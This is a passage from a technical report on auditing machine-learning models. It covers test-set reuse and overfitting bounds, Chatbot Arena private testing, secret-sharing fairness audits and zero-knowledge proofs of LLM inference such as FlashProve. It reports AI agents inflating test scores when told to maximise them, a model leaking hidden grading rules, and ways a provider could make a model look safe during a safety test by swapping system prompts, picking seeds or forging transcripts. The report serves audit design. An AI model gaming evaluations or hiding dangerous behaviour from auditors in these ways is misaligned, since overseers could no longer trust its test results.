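One way to restore a guarantee is to count how much the provider could have learned. If all the auditor's answers so far fit into $b$ bits, the provider can have received at most $2^b$ different sets of answers, so it can have built at most $2^b$ different models in response. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them at once. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the result in a form that gives the margin

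$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 2^{b}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases and $\delta$ is the chance that the margin fails.

With 10,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 1 in 1,000, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points before any feedback. After 50 pass-or-fail answers (50 bits), it is 4.6 points. Reducing it to 1.9 points again would take about 55,600 cases.

The bound assumes that the provider uses every bit in the most damaging way possible, so the actual error will usually be much smaller. But it covers only what the provider learns from the auditor's answers. If some of the test cases leak, the count of bits is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

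### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a hidden test set, or holdout, be reused more times. It compares a model's score on its training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm only confirms this, a one-bit answer. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added. The noise provides differential privacy for the test cases, so the answers reveal little about any one of them.

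Noise weakens the coin-tossing attack. If the auditor adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score, the attacker can no longer reliably tell which sets of guesses were lucky, and the vote among 1,000 sets scores about 57 per cent instead of 71. The attacker would need about 11,000 sets to get back to 71. But honest providers also get noisy scores, which may be off by 10 points.

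Thresholdout adds noise more sparingly than this. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitted models as a drawback. A dishonest provider could use it up by deliberately submitting overfitted models.

### The Ladder

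Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is to publish only clear improvements. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, say 2 percentage points. If a model's error rate is more than $\eta$ below the best published so far, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one. An error rate can fall by 2 points at most about 50 times, so for the great majority of submissions in a long competition, entrants learn only that their model was not a clear improvement.

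With $k$ submissions and $n$ cases, the error in the Ladder's best published score is at most of the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. If the organiser publishes every score, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter, but can increase the error tenfold when every score is published. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes eight times as many cases, instead of the usual four.

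Blum and Hardt recalculated the scores from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The 1,785 submissions from 200 teams ended up in almost the same order. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the experiment mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition.

The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This would matter if a provider could enter an audit through subsidiaries. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported severe overfitting when the test set is small.

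Publishing results on several criteria also weakens this protection, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the number of cases needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the order of $\sqrt{k}$. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt, and combined them by majority vote. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks:

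| Feedback to the attacker | Gap between reused and fresh test data (90th percentile) | Attacker came first on the reused data only |
|---|---|---|
| New records in one overall score | 4.1 points | 49% of trials |
| Scores on each task, for models that no earlier one beat or matched throughout | 8.4 points | 95% of trials |

An auditor who reports accuracy, a fairness gap and calibration separately gives this richer kind of feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary model development.

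### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers tested many variants of a model in private and published only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first quarter of 2025.

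The team tested the effect by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper discloses that some of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. The operators pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Each score in the experiment had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

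The size of the advantage was also disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation put it at about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for only ten. LMArena objected that the simulated variants differed by an arbitrary amount, and estimated the gain from 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It also said the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is the operators' best argument, since votes cast after the provider has chosen a variant cannot have influenced the choice. Commit-sample-prove relies on fresh cases for the same reason.

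Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage a developer gains by learning voters' preferences from earlier data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

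Singh and colleagues also called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena said it had published the policy in March 2024, that any provider could use private testing, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, but the operators adopted neither measure. Under its April 2026 policy, the leaderboard, now called Arena, still lets providers test several variants, sends them the results privately and removes the variants afterwards. It marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods, but neither would show how many variants a provider had discarded.

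### How much overfitting has occurred

Heavily used test sets have remained more reliable than the theory would suggest. Researchers who rebuilt the test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet found that accuracy fell by between 3 and 15 per cent, but the models kept nearly the same order. Most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to the public scores, but *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies some competitions in which public scores differed widely from those on the hidden part of the test set.

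Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and text tasks and deliberately chose settings such as the learning rate by their scores on the test set. Compared with the usual practice of choosing them on separate data, this inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points on average, depending on the model and task. When all the models had the same advantage, the best one stayed first on every task.

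That is more reassuring for a leaderboard than for an audit. An audit compares each model with a fixed pass mark, so a score inflated by 2 points can make a failing model pass even if the ranking is correct. The experiment also covered only 30 random settings at a time, a much weaker method than the voting attack.

Bertran and colleagues studied AI agents that do machine-learning research autonomously. On eight datasets, the agents did as well when told only whether each model had beaten the previous best as when they saw the full score. On the five classification tasks, the test scores of agents given only this yes-or-no feedback were within 1.9 points of their scores on data they had never used. But when agents had direct access to the test cases and were told to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 test scores exceeded the corresponding score on unseen data by more than 10 per cent.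 Ordinary developers may overfit little because they aren't trying to, but an auditor can't assume the same of a provider under pressure to pass.

Leaked test cases do far more damage than feedback does. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four language models keep writing after they answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same tests, including 96 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5 points. These figures probably overstate the effect, because a model might have solved some leaked items without seeing them before.

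Hidden tests can leak too. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced grading rules that weren't in its instructions. One task asked for a four-part harmony, and when researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it produced the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Its predecessor produced such rules on only one task.

### Reusing a test set in zero-knowledge audits

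In most of the proofs described so far, the provider sees the test cases, so each audit needs a new set. At 10,000 cases per audit, 50 audits would require 500,000 cases.

An auditor can spread this cost by testing many providers on the same day. If 20 providers commit to their models before the auditor reveals one set of 10,000 cases, the margin that holds for all 20 models at once is 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 for a single model. But a provider that misses the date has to wait for the next set, which could delay an urgent update.

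The alternative is to run the model on cases that stay hidden, using encryption or secure multi-party computation. This is slow, as pvCNN's estimated eight and a half hours per image showed. The auditor can then reuse the cases, and how long they last depends on how much each answer reveals. The bit-counting bound gives these margins for 10,000 cases and 50 attempts:

| What the provider learns from each attempt | Margin |
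|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with no further use of the set after the first pass | 2.4 points |
| Pass or fail | 4.6 points |
| Score to the nearest percentage point | 10.9 points |
| Exact score | 15.3 points |

The first row is so low because every answer before the first pass is a fail, so the provider learns only how often it has failed. Zero-knowledge proofs suit this approach because they can give a single pass-or-fail answer for several limits, such as those on accuracy, fairness and calibration. But a provider that fails won't know which limit it missed or by how much, and customers can't compare two models that both passed.

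Even with fresh cases each time, a provider can keep trying until a bad model passes by chance. A model with a 1 per cent chance of passing each audit has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of 50. A public log would expose repeated attempts if the provider had to register each commitment before the auditor drew the cases. The log would then show every result and count abandoned attempts as failures. To keep the total risk of passing a bad model at 1 per cent over 50 attempts, an auditor can set the risk for each at 1 in 5,000, which requires about 85 per cent more cases per audit.

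The log would also reveal how often a company's models fail, which the company may consider a trade secret. The same model gets a different commitment each time it is committed with a new random string, so outsiders could count attempts but not distinct models. A company could still hide its failures by registering models under another company's name, unless someone checks who owns each entrant.

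An auditor who uses a hidden set regularly can limit the number of answers in advance. With 10,000 cases, the margin reaches 3 points after 15 pass-or-fail answers and 4 points after 35. Bertran and colleagues also limited the number of successes. With 5,000 cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, their margin at 95 per cent confidence rose from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the last. An honest provider that releases frequent updates would soon reach such a limit, and the auditor would have to pay for a new set.

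An auditor with 50,000 hidden cases could divide them into five sets and use each set for ten answers. The margin would be about 2.7 points after ten answers on a set, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of error for each set. Using all 50,000 cases every time would reduce the margin to 2.1 points after 50 answers, but each audit would require five times as much computation. A leak could also spoil the entire collection, whereas with rotating sets it might spoil only one set.

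## Blind Justice and fairness audits with encrypted group membership

An auditor can't calculate the gap between two groups without knowing who belongs to each, and many companies don't have that information. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6 per cent of its US members. Other companies may not ask for this information, or may not want their staff to hold it.

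A zero-knowledge proof can't supply missing information about group membership, because a provider can only prove statements about data it holds. OATH, Franzese and colleagues' audit of live queries, hides customers' attributes from the auditor but not from the provider. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) used secure multi-party computation to hide them from both.

### Splitting a secret in two

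Suppose a customer's secret is 1 if she belongs to group B and 0 if she belongs to group A. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 101 counts as 1. Her secret is 1, and her browser picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37. It sends 37 to the regulator and 1 − 37 = −36, which wraps around to 64, to the provider. The provider learns nothing from 64, because a secret of 0 and a random number of 36 would have produced the same share. The two shares add up to 101, which wraps around to her secret, 1.

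The two parties can also count group members without learning who they are:

| Customer | Secret | Regulator's share | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Each party adds up its own column, and the totals, 24 and 78, sum to 102, which is 2 modulo 100. If the provider approved customers 1 and 2, the parties add only those two rows and get 19 and 82, which sum to 101, or 1 modulo 100. Group B therefore has two members, one of whom was approved.

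This shortcut works when both parties know the decisions. If the model and its decisions must stay hidden from the regulator, the parties have to multiply hidden numbers, which requires them to exchange extra messages. Kilbertus and colleagues' system does this using arithmetic modulo $2^{64}$.

### Certifying, training and checking

Certifying an existing model requires users to send their ordinary data, such as income, to the regulator and a share of their group membership to each party. The provider enters its weights into the joint computation. Both parties learn whether the model passed, and the regulator also receives a hash of the weights, which acts as a commitment. The hash includes no random string, so it hides the weights only because there are too many possible models to try.

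A customer who is later refused a mortgage can ask the regulator to check the decision. The provider enters its model again into the joint computation, which compares the model's hash with the certified hash and reruns the decision. This catches a provider that swapped models, but only if a customer whose decision changed makes a complaint.

The two parties can also train a fair model together. For this, users send their ordinary data to the provider, and the computation adjusts the weights while keeping group membership hidden. The fairness guarantee covers only the people in the training data. Certification makes it harder for the provider to fit a model to the test, because the provider doesn't see the test cases' ordinary data.

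Kilbertus and colleagues tested the system on a laptop with logistic regression:

| Dataset | People | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 512 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| Adult | 16,384 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| Police stops | 65,536 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

These times leave out some preparation that the parties can do in advance. To achieve them, the team replaced the sigmoid with three straight lines and decimal fractions with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of a conventional method for training fair models. COMPAS was the hardest case because it has seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. On COMPAS, strict fairness limits tended to produce a model that gave everyone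 a negative prediction.

The certificate has a weakness that resembles FairZK's. Kilbertus and colleagues wanted to limit the ratio of the groups' approval rates, but the system actually tests

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,(\theta\cdot x_i)\right|\le c,$$

where $z_i$ is a person's group, $\bar z$ its average, $x_i$ the ordinary data, $\theta$ the weights and $c$ the limit. This is the covariance between group membership and the model's raw score. A provider can lower it by shrinking all the weights, which changes no approvals, and one of the training methods the team tried passed the test in just this way. Counting actual approvals inside the computation would prevent this but take more work.

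If the provider and the regulator colluded, they could add their shares and learn every user's race or sex. A hacker who broke into both could do the same. The privacy guarantee also assumes that both parties follow the protocol. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) describes a certification scheme that withstands a cheating provider. But it lets the provider know the regulator's sample, which would expose the scheme to the attack that Luck and colleagues demonstrated.

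### A third party that collects the answers

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) adapted secret sharing to recruitment. Job applicants may feel pressured to answer an employer's questions about ethnicity or health, so an independent third party asks them after they have received their result. The third party splits each answer into two shares, sends one to the employer and deletes the original. It creates dummy shares for applicants who decline, so the employer can't tell who answered. The joint computation ignores the dummy shares.

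The third party sees each answer before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it more than users had to trust the regulator in *Blind Justice*. Kilbertus and colleagues avoided such an arrangement partly because of the risk of hacking.

The team tested the software at InfoJobs, a large European job platform, where it processed 1.78 million applications for 8,429 jobs in about 46 minutes. But the company simulated the third party internally, so it held both sets of shares. The test also used only the age and gender that applicants had already given the platform. The test therefore showed that the computation is fast enough, but it did not show that applicants would take part or that their answers would stay private.

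*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed European job seekers, recruiting 833 people and analysing 795 responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, average acceptance of data sharing was 76 if the data were anonymised and encrypted, and 86 if they were also split between parties. Respondents preferred research centres (77) to commercial companies (57) for storing the data. Acceptance was 40 without payment and 80 with a $5 gift card. Respondents ranked payment among the least important features, yet it had the largest influence on their choices between hypothetical schemes. All were paid survey participants, so the general public may be less willing.

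### Randomised answers

People can also protect themselves with randomised response, the technique P2NIA uses to disguise a model's decisions. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a version with two coins, in which a respondent answers truthfully if the first lands tails and otherwise answers according to the second. A quarter of answers are then false, and any answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, which corresponds to differential privacy with $\varepsilon=\ln 3$.

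False group labels make the groups look more alike. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of 1,000 people in group A and 40 per cent of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 20 points. If 10 per cent of the labels in each group flip at random, recorded group A contains 900 people from A and 100 from B. The model approved 540 of those from A and 40 of those from B, or 58 per cent overall. The rate for recorded group B is 42 per cent, so the measured gap is 16 points.

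Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give the general rule:

$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of people recorded in group A who belong to B, and $\beta$ is the share recorded in B who belong to A. Both are 0.1 in the example, so the auditor divides 16 by 0.8 and recovers the true gap of 20.

Dividing by 0.8 also increases the sampling error. With correct labels, the 95 per cent margin on this gap would be 4.3 points, and after the correction it is 5.4. The variance is 59 per cent higher, so the auditor needs 59 per cent more people for the same precision. With the two-coin method, the auditor needs about four times as many.

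Flipped group labels are a bigger problem for an audit when the groups differ in size. If group B is a tenth of the population and 10 per cent of all labels flip, half the people recorded in group B belong to A. A true gap of 20 percentage points then appears as 9.8, and correcting for the flipped labels requires more than two and a half times as many people as an audit with correct labels.

The correction works only if respondents randomise honestly. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) enforces this with zero-knowledge proofs. The respondent commits to an answer and some random numbers before receiving random numbers from the server. The two sets of numbers together determine whether the answer flips, and the respondent proves that the final report follows from them. Neither side can choose whether the answer flips, but a respondent can still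 commit to a false answer.

### Race inferred from surnames and addresses

LinkedIn mostly estimates race without asking. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places:

$$\Pr(r\mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')}.$$

Here $r$ is race, $s$ is surname and $g$ is location. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B, but a member of B is three times as likely as a member of A to live in a particular area. Someone with that surname who lives in that area then has a two-in-three chance of belonging to B. The audit counts this person as two-thirds of a member of B and one-third of a member of A.

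These fractions can give a seriously wrong gap even when every probability is correct. Suppose half the applicants each have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group A, and the other half each have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group B. The model approves 56 per cent of the first half and 44 per cent of the second, so the weighted calculation gives a gap of 7.2 points. That is right if the model approves both groups at the same rate within each half. But the model would also approve 56 and 44 per cent of the two halves if it approved 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B in each, a gap of 20 points. The auditor can't distinguish these cases without knowing some people's actual race. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) mention earlier warnings that such proxies often underestimate bias.

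LinkedIn keeps the probabilities with one team and the model's results with another. The teams match members through doubly encrypted identifiers. The first team then calculates weighted totals from the encrypted results, and the second decrypts only each group's average. LinkedIn randomises self-reported answers with $\varepsilon=4.5$ before adding them to the data, which changes about 5 per cent of the answers.

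Osoba and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the two ranking systems they describe. However, they counted a gap as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals didn't overlap. For two groups with equal margins of error, the gap must be about 1.4 times as large as in an ordinary significance test. The audit also left out members in some US states because of privacy laws. In one test, ranking quality for every group was below 80 per cent of the figure for the full test data, which suggests that the audited members differed from the rest. Since both teams work for LinkedIn, outsiders have to trust the company to keep them separate.

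### False and missing answers

People may also lie about their group or refuse to name it. Lamy and colleagues' correction can handle lies if the auditor can estimate how common they are and if those who lie get the same decisions as the rest of their group. Refusals distort the audit more when they depend on the decision. In the earlier example, suppose half of the 600 rejected members of group B decline to answer and everyone else responds. The approval rate in group B then appears to be 400 out of 700, or 57 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.

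Asking applicants after the decision, as in the recruitment system, makes them freer to refuse but makes this bias more likely. He, Baranowska and colleagues suggest statistical corrections for missing answers and say that how hiring outcomes affect people's willingness to respond is still an open question.

### What the published gap reveals

Even if the computation leaks nothing, its result may reveal a person's group. Hamman and colleagues showed how a developer can learn the group by comparing the results for two models that differ in one decision. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the first model's approval rate is 0.200 higher for group A than for group B. The second model also approves one person whom the first refused. If the gap rises to 0.201, that person belongs to group A, and if it falls to 0.199, they belong to group B.

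Repeating this for everyone takes about as many queries as there are people, but exposing a small group takes fewer. If only 100 of 10,000 people belong to the smaller group, identifying them all takes on the order of 500 queries. Hiding the model makes the attack harder to notice, because the auditor can't see that two submissions are nearly identical. A pass-or-fail answer reveals less, but a provider could still learn someone's group by submitting a model so close to the limit that one decision changes the verdict.

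Differential privacy prevents this if the noise added to the published gap is large enough to hide the effect of any one person's group. That effect is at most about 0.2 points when both groups have 1,000 members, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If one group had only 20 members, the standard deviation would be about 15 points, which would make most results useless. Hamman and colleagues' method adapts the noise to the actual group sizes and adds a further allowance so that the amount of noise doesn't reveal anything. A simpler method would have to assume the smallest possible group every time.

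A jointly trained model can leak information too. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that training a model to be fair makes it easier to tell whether a particular person was in the training data, especially for members of disadvantaged groups. Secret sharing protects the data during training but doesn't prevent this.

### Hidden groups and hidden models together

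Recent systems tend either to hide the group labels or to prove which model made the decisions. The mortgage audit by Uddin and colleagues runs the model inside the proof, but the bank already knows each applicant's race. The recruitment and LinkedIn systems hide group membership but don't prove that a committed model made the company's decisions. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) has several institutions train one model while keeping their records separate. A verifier calculates fairness gaps from their encrypted statistics, but encryption alone can't show that an institution calculated those statistics honestly.

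An auditor could combine the two kinds of protection. The provider would commit to its model and give the regulator a proof of inference for each decision on the test cases. Both parties would know the decisions, so they could count each group's approvals by adding shares, as in the three-customer example. But a dishonest provider could report a sum of 83 instead of 82, which would raise the count of approvals in group B from one to two. To prevent that, each customer would also have to give the regulator a commitment to the share they sent the provider, and the provider would have to prove that it added those shares correctly.

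## FlashProve and proofs of safety test results for large language models

Most of the models in the audits so far return a decision or a label. A large language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its network again for each one. A safety test suite may contain thousands of prompts, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and score the model by how many replies are harmful. To prove such a score, a provider must first prove that the committed model generated the replies.

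### Evaluation attestations in 2024

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed a "verifiable evaluation attestation" in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. It contains the test results, a hash of the model's weights, and proofs that weights with this hash produced the results. To check that a reply came from the tested model, a customer still needs a proof of inference with the same hash for that reply.

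The provider proves each test case separately, then decides how much to publish. Releasing all the proofs together with the model's outputs takes the least computation. Anyone can then calculate further measures from the outputs. For instance, outputs published to attest to a face recognition model's overall accuracy might later show that the model does much better on white and male faces. But a competitor could also use the outputs to train a copy of the model. To avoid this, the provider can build a further circuit that checks the individual proofs, compares the outputs with the correct answers and reveals only the total. This takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the scoring code.

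South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including classifiers of handwritten digits, a random forest and nanoGPT, a small language model modelled on GPT-2. The complete attestation for one digit classifier was under 100 megabytes. Language models required much more computation because every token needed its own proof, but the provider could generate the whole reply first and then prove the tokens in parallel.

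A provider could avoid keeping customers waiting by sending the reply immediately and the proof later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". To save computation, the provider could prove only the replies that somebody challenges, either at random or because they look suspicious.

Zero-knowledge proofs remained impractical for large models for some time. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Xie, Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that proving one token from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 took 150 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token reply would take more than 41 hours.

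### What FlashProve commits to and proves

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a system that proves which model wrote a reply. The company tested it onLlama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters, rather than on its own Claude models. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that AI developers also have reason to want such proofs, which could expose insiders or intruders who tamper with a deployed model.

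The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this step takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the provider then records every step of the model's calculation and proves that the steps used the committed weights and led to the stated output. The auditor needs the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. The method hides the weights and intermediate values, but not the architecture.

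Much of the speed comes from the design of the test model. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it runs only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Many of its layers have one expert that always runs and 128 others, from which a small network called the router picks one, so about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token. FlashProve proves the calculations of only the experts that ran. It also has to prove that the router picked the right expert, or a dishonest provider could substitute a different one. The proof doesn't reveal which expert the router picked.

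Batching requests also saves time. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report, one request of 1,024 tokens took about 58 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or just over 9 seconds per request, because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights. The headline speed of 110 tokens a second comes from this batch. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, but batches of that size were unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

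The 110 tokens include the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered a full window of 1,024 tokens but checked only the first token of the reply. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time. The speed was about 39 tokens a second, counting only those reply tokens.

Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an auditor can verify it in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model without a proof, and about 94 times as much when the system without proofs ran at its highest tested load. Both figures compare proving with the stage in which a model reads a text all at once. Writing a reply token by token usually takes longer, so the overhead relative to a complete conversation may be lower.

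### Limits of the prototype

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including prompt and reply. It also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) points out. Commercial services usually pick tokens partly at random.

The proof applies to a version of Maverick that has weights rounded to 4 bits and calculates only with whole numbers. If a company serves a more precise version, the two may pick different tokens, and a genuine reply could then fail the check. The rounded version's safety score also might not hold for the more precise one, just as lower precision changed the fairness verdict in Zhang and Chu's employment test.

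Each proof comes after the reply. This delay matters less for an audit than for live use, where a customer could act on a reply from a compromised server before the proof failed.

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. FlashProve has a slow verifier, written in Lean, that provably accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. It also has a fast verifier, written in C++, that agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but nobody has proved that the two always agree. Someone also has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the protocol in the paper.

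The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. This poses little risk to an auditor, since soundness has to hold even against a provider that writes its own software. The provider bears the risk, because a bug that left out some of the random masking could leak information about the weights.

### DeepProve and Attestable

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove every token of replies from two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The start-up Attestable announced results for Gemma 4 31B in August 2026. Anthropic compared FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that ran on a small desktop machine, the DGX Spark.

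| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to verify a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 17.7 hours |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 0.2 to 0.6 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 s |

The models, hardware and input lengths all differ, so the table is not a ranking. DeepProve reached 31 tokens a second when it spread the work over several machines. Attestable and FlashProve each used one H100, but Attestable's model may use nearly twice as many parameters per token. If all 31 billion of its parameters are active, the two systems handle a similar number of parameters per second.

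Attestable accepts inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, which would make it more useful for long tests. However, noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurements. As of 12 August, outsiders therefore could not check its security claims. FlashProve's code and specification are public.

### The cost of an audit

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, and each prompt and its reply together come to 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, proving all the replies takes

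$$\frac{1{,}000\times 1{,}000}{110}\approx 9{,}100\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 2.5 hours on one H100. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is less than $8. The same million tokens would have taken VerInf more than a year and a half on its desktop machine.

The proofs would total about 19 gigabytes, and verifying them one after another would take nearly five hours. A single thread takes only 21 seconds to verify a proof, compared with 17 seconds for all 24 threads together, so an auditor with enough memory could check 24 proofs at once and finish in about 15 minutes.

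Tests of AI agents are much longer, because an agent may work on one task for hours. A billion tokens of transcripts would take about 2,500 GPU-hours to prove, or roughly a day on 100 chips. This assumes that the GPU time per token stays the same for long transcripts, which FlashProve can't yet handle. The proofs would fill about 18 terabytes at their present size.

An auditor could avoid most of this computation by spot-checking, as OATH does with customers' decisions. Suppose the billion tokens form 10,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each, and the provider commits to all of them before the auditor draws a sample. If 1 per cent of the transcripts are forged, 299 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one and would take about 75 GPU-hours. But in a safety test a single transcript may matter, for example if it shows the agent breaking into a real server. If the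 provider forged only that one, 299 checks would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

### System prompts and random choices

A dishonest provider wants its model to do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, which is much easier to arrange than the good performance it would want in an accuracy audit. Even if the provider can't alter the committed weights, it can still alter almost everything else about how the model is run.

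Most services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each customer's message. A provider could run the test with "refuse anything risky" in the system prompt and then remove that instruction. Commitments can prevent this because the system prompt is part of the model's input. The auditor can read the prompt, or the provider can commit to it and use it as a private input to the proof. Later proofs of inference must then use the same commitment. This doesn't help when business customers write their own system prompts, so the auditor would need to test a range of them.

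A provider could also exploit the randomness in how a model generates text. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with a probability of 60 per cent and complies otherwise, and that its first token determines which it does. If it were tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, it would refuse every time and get a perfect score. Customers of a service that samples tokens at random would still get harmful replies to 40 per cent of such requests.

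A test that samples at random avoids this problem but lets the provider choose the seed, the number that determines the random choices. The provider could rerun each prompt with new seeds until the model refused, and prove only the refusals. This would take fewer than two attempts per prompt on average. The provider and the auditor should therefore generate the seeds jointly after the provider commits to the model, as OATH does for each customer. The proof would also have to cover the sampling step.

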